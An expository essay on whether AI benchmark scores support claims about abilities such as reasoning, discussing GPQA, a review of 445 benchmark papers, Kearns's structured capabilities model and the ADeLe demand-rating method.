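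People have made different claims based on the same chess rating. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The further a claim goes beyond what a test directly measures, the more evidence it needs. If a model can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably do the linear algebra exercises in a textbook. Showing that the model reasons like a human expert takes much more evidence, because human reasoning includes common sense and adapting to new situations.

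Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name includes "Google-proof" because a web search should not be enough to find the answers. Researchers were still reporting GPQA results in 2026. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI developer that presents its GPQA score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. One could use such a score to claim that a model can answer questions of this kind, that it can answer graduate-level science questions generally, or that it has a general reasoning ability beyond what human specialists know.

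The content supports well the claim that the benchmark measures specialised knowledge, since experts wrote the questions, and experts answer them much better than other people do. But that gap in scores counts against the claim that it measures general reasoning. If reasoning were enough, clever people from other fields would do about as well as the experts. The questions also cover only three sciences, and the experts may have left out some topics within them.

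A model can reach the right answer in several ways. It can work it out, remember it from training, rule out the implausible options or guess. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score

k + (1 − k) / 4.

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 42 percent corresponds to knowing only about 23 percent of the answers. Testers could ask the same questions without the options to see how much the format matters. They could also find out how much the model had memorised by asking new questions.

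The convergent and discriminant evidence is hard to interpret because GPQA scores probably correlate almost as well with scores on coding tests as with scores on other science tests, a problem that affects every benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest using the exams that doctoral students take to qualify for research as an outcome outside the test. A high correlation with those exams would support the claim about graduate-level science, but not the one about general reasoning.

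Cheng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics, and one improved on GPQA's hardest section while the other got worse. If the training had strengthened a general reasoning ability that GPQA measures, both should have improved. The changes are small, so this is only a hint. Overall, a high GPQA score is good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice science questions, but much weaker evidence of general reasoning.

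### How current benchmarks fare

Few benchmark designers present such an argument. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how designers justify their benchmarks. A keyword search and then GPT-4o mini narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about the ability tested, the task, the scoring and the conclusions.

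| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 53% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16% |

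Forty-eight percent of the definitions were of abilities whose meaning researchers dispute. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In at least 27 percent, the designers chose some questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use numbers that are easy to work with because calculators are banned. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

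Almost every paper had a weakness, but that does not make almost every benchmark invalid, because a designer may have built a good test and said little about why it is good. Two experts reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged only 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

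Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the ability, test only that ability, and choose questions that represent the whole task. They should explain the limits of any questions they reuse and prepare for the possibility that models have already seen the answers. They should also use statistics to compare models, study the mistakes models make, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

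Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Its designers stated clearly what it covers, wrote new questions and reported how much scores varied between runs. They attributed the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but did not measure how much each contributes. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests their training data included some of the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning needs to explain the connection.

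### Separating ability from size

A designer can follow all eight recommendations and still not know whether a score reflects a particular ability or just a larger model. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* is meant to separate the effects of ability and size by combining two older methods. One, from psychology, explains many test scores in terms of a few hidden abilities but doesn't account for the size of each model. The other, from computer science, predicts scores from size but counts every quirk of a test as part of an ability.

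The combined model has two parts:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error.

Here w is the effect of size on an ability, and the loading is how strongly a test depends on that ability. The error covers anything specific to one test, such as an awkward answer format. Kearns also adjusts the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped way they rise with ability.

Suppose models with 7 billion parameters average 2 units of an ability, and the ability rises by 1 unit with every tenfold increase in size. Models with 70 billion parameters should average 3. If the scores of one 7-billion-parameter model put it at 2.8, size accounts for 2 of those units, and the remaining 0.8 must come from something else, perhaps better training data.

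Kearns fitted the structured model to results from 4,395 language models on 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The standard psychological method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tests had in common. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent. The first relates to simple tasks such as counting objects, the second to tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of several changes in a row. Each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before.

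The thesis's results cast doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size found nearly the same three factors, with shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve seems to have split up the general factor, not the adjustment for size.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a kind of question the method had not used. For each of the 19 kinds, he estimated abilities from the other 18. He then used the lower-scoring 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities relate to scores on the kind left out, and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the older method from computer science and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

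Knowing a model's abilities was clearly more useful than knowing its size, but the advantage over the older method is much less certain. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 kinds of question, and the difference in average error could easily be due to chance. About 70 percent of that difference comes from one kind of question, about when someone could have done something during the day. All 19 kinds come from one multiple-choice collection, so the experiment does not show that the method can predict scores on a different kind of benchmark, let alone performance at work.

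### Rating what each question demands

Kearns had to work out what each factor meant after the analysis had produced it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, ADeLe, that instead begins with 18 written scales, each describing a kind of demand that a question can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, which means that the question does not make this demand, to a top level of 5 or more.

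GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

A language model then answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To prevent other demands from distorting the result, Zhou and colleagues count only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It correctly answered 62 percent of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower that percentage to below 40, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

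Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It will probably fail a chemistry question that requires level 3 reasoning and level 4 knowledge, and we can infer from the ratings that the likely cause is a lack of knowledge. A plain score would record the same mistake as a failure of "scientific reasoning".

Comparing how demanding benchmarks are can settle some disputes about whether AI can reason. Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the research, reports in its summary *ADeLe* that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15 percent on another, because the second demands much more.

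The ratings also show what a benchmark requires besides the ability it names. A Chinese civil service exam that AI researchers use to test logical reasoning also requires considerable levels of most of the other abilities. In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team scores 14 benchmarks for construct validity. Nine get 0 percent, including one based on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The highest score is 40 percent.

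These scores make the benchmarks look worse than they are. The team does not give its formula, but the figures match the number of claimed abilities that a benchmark does measure, divided by the number of abilities that are claimed, measured or both. A test that measured its one claimed ability perfectly but also required five others would get 17 percent. A written logic test has to require some reading, which does little harm if every model being compared reads well enough.

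### How well the ratings predict success

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They scored these predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5.

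The average was 0.84 for new questions from tasks that the program had already seen, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. The probabilities were also accurate, off by an average of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. If the program gave a 70 percent chance of success to a large batch of questions from new tasks, the model would typically get between 68 and 72 percent of them right.

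A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well as the program that used the ratings on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. Training it also took 300 hours for each model, compared with four seconds for the ratings program.

Microsoft says in its summary that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

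The newest of the 15 models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. The hardest questions were not too hard for the best of these models, so the first version of ADeLe would not measure the leading models of late 2026 well. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that progress has been fast since then and is asking other researchers to help build new versions. Some scales also had little data. For example, the estimates for understanding other minds were based on only about 300 questions.

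A harder problem is whether the 18 scales correspond to 18 abilities. Questions that rate high on one scale tend to rate high on others, and a few pairs of scales correlate above 0.8. When a model fails a question that rates high on several scales, it is hard to tell which demand caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as all 18, so good predictions are not enough to show that the list of abilities is right.

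### Whether a useful test needs a theory

The psychologists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen argued in 2007 that the evidence a test needs depends on what people use it for. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of using olympiad scores to predict how well models do at linear algebra. The scores are valid for that purpose if they predict reliably, even if people disagree about whether olympiad problems measure mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition. The ADeLe Team comes close to this position, writing that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers check its predictive power.

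This argument is strong for anyone who has to choose a model soon. A company that wants its invoices checked needs to know which model makes the fewest mistakes with invoices, and a theory of reasoning would not help it much. Requiring a complete network of abilities before using any test would also rule out most of the tests people find useful, including many in psychology.

The weakness appears when the systems change. An insurer can charge young drivers more without knowing whether inexperience or recklessness causes their accidents. But its table of premiums by age is useless for a two-year-old self-driving car, because the car's age is unrelated to what makes young people dangerous drivers. Someone who knew the cause would see that the table did not apply. AI developers release systems that work in new ways far more often than insurers meet new kinds of driver.

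A company can deal with this by rechecking its predictions whenever it changes models, which is much easier than settling what reasoning is. But rechecking is not enough for a developer who announces that a model can reason, because people will assume the announcement covers tasks that nobody has checked.
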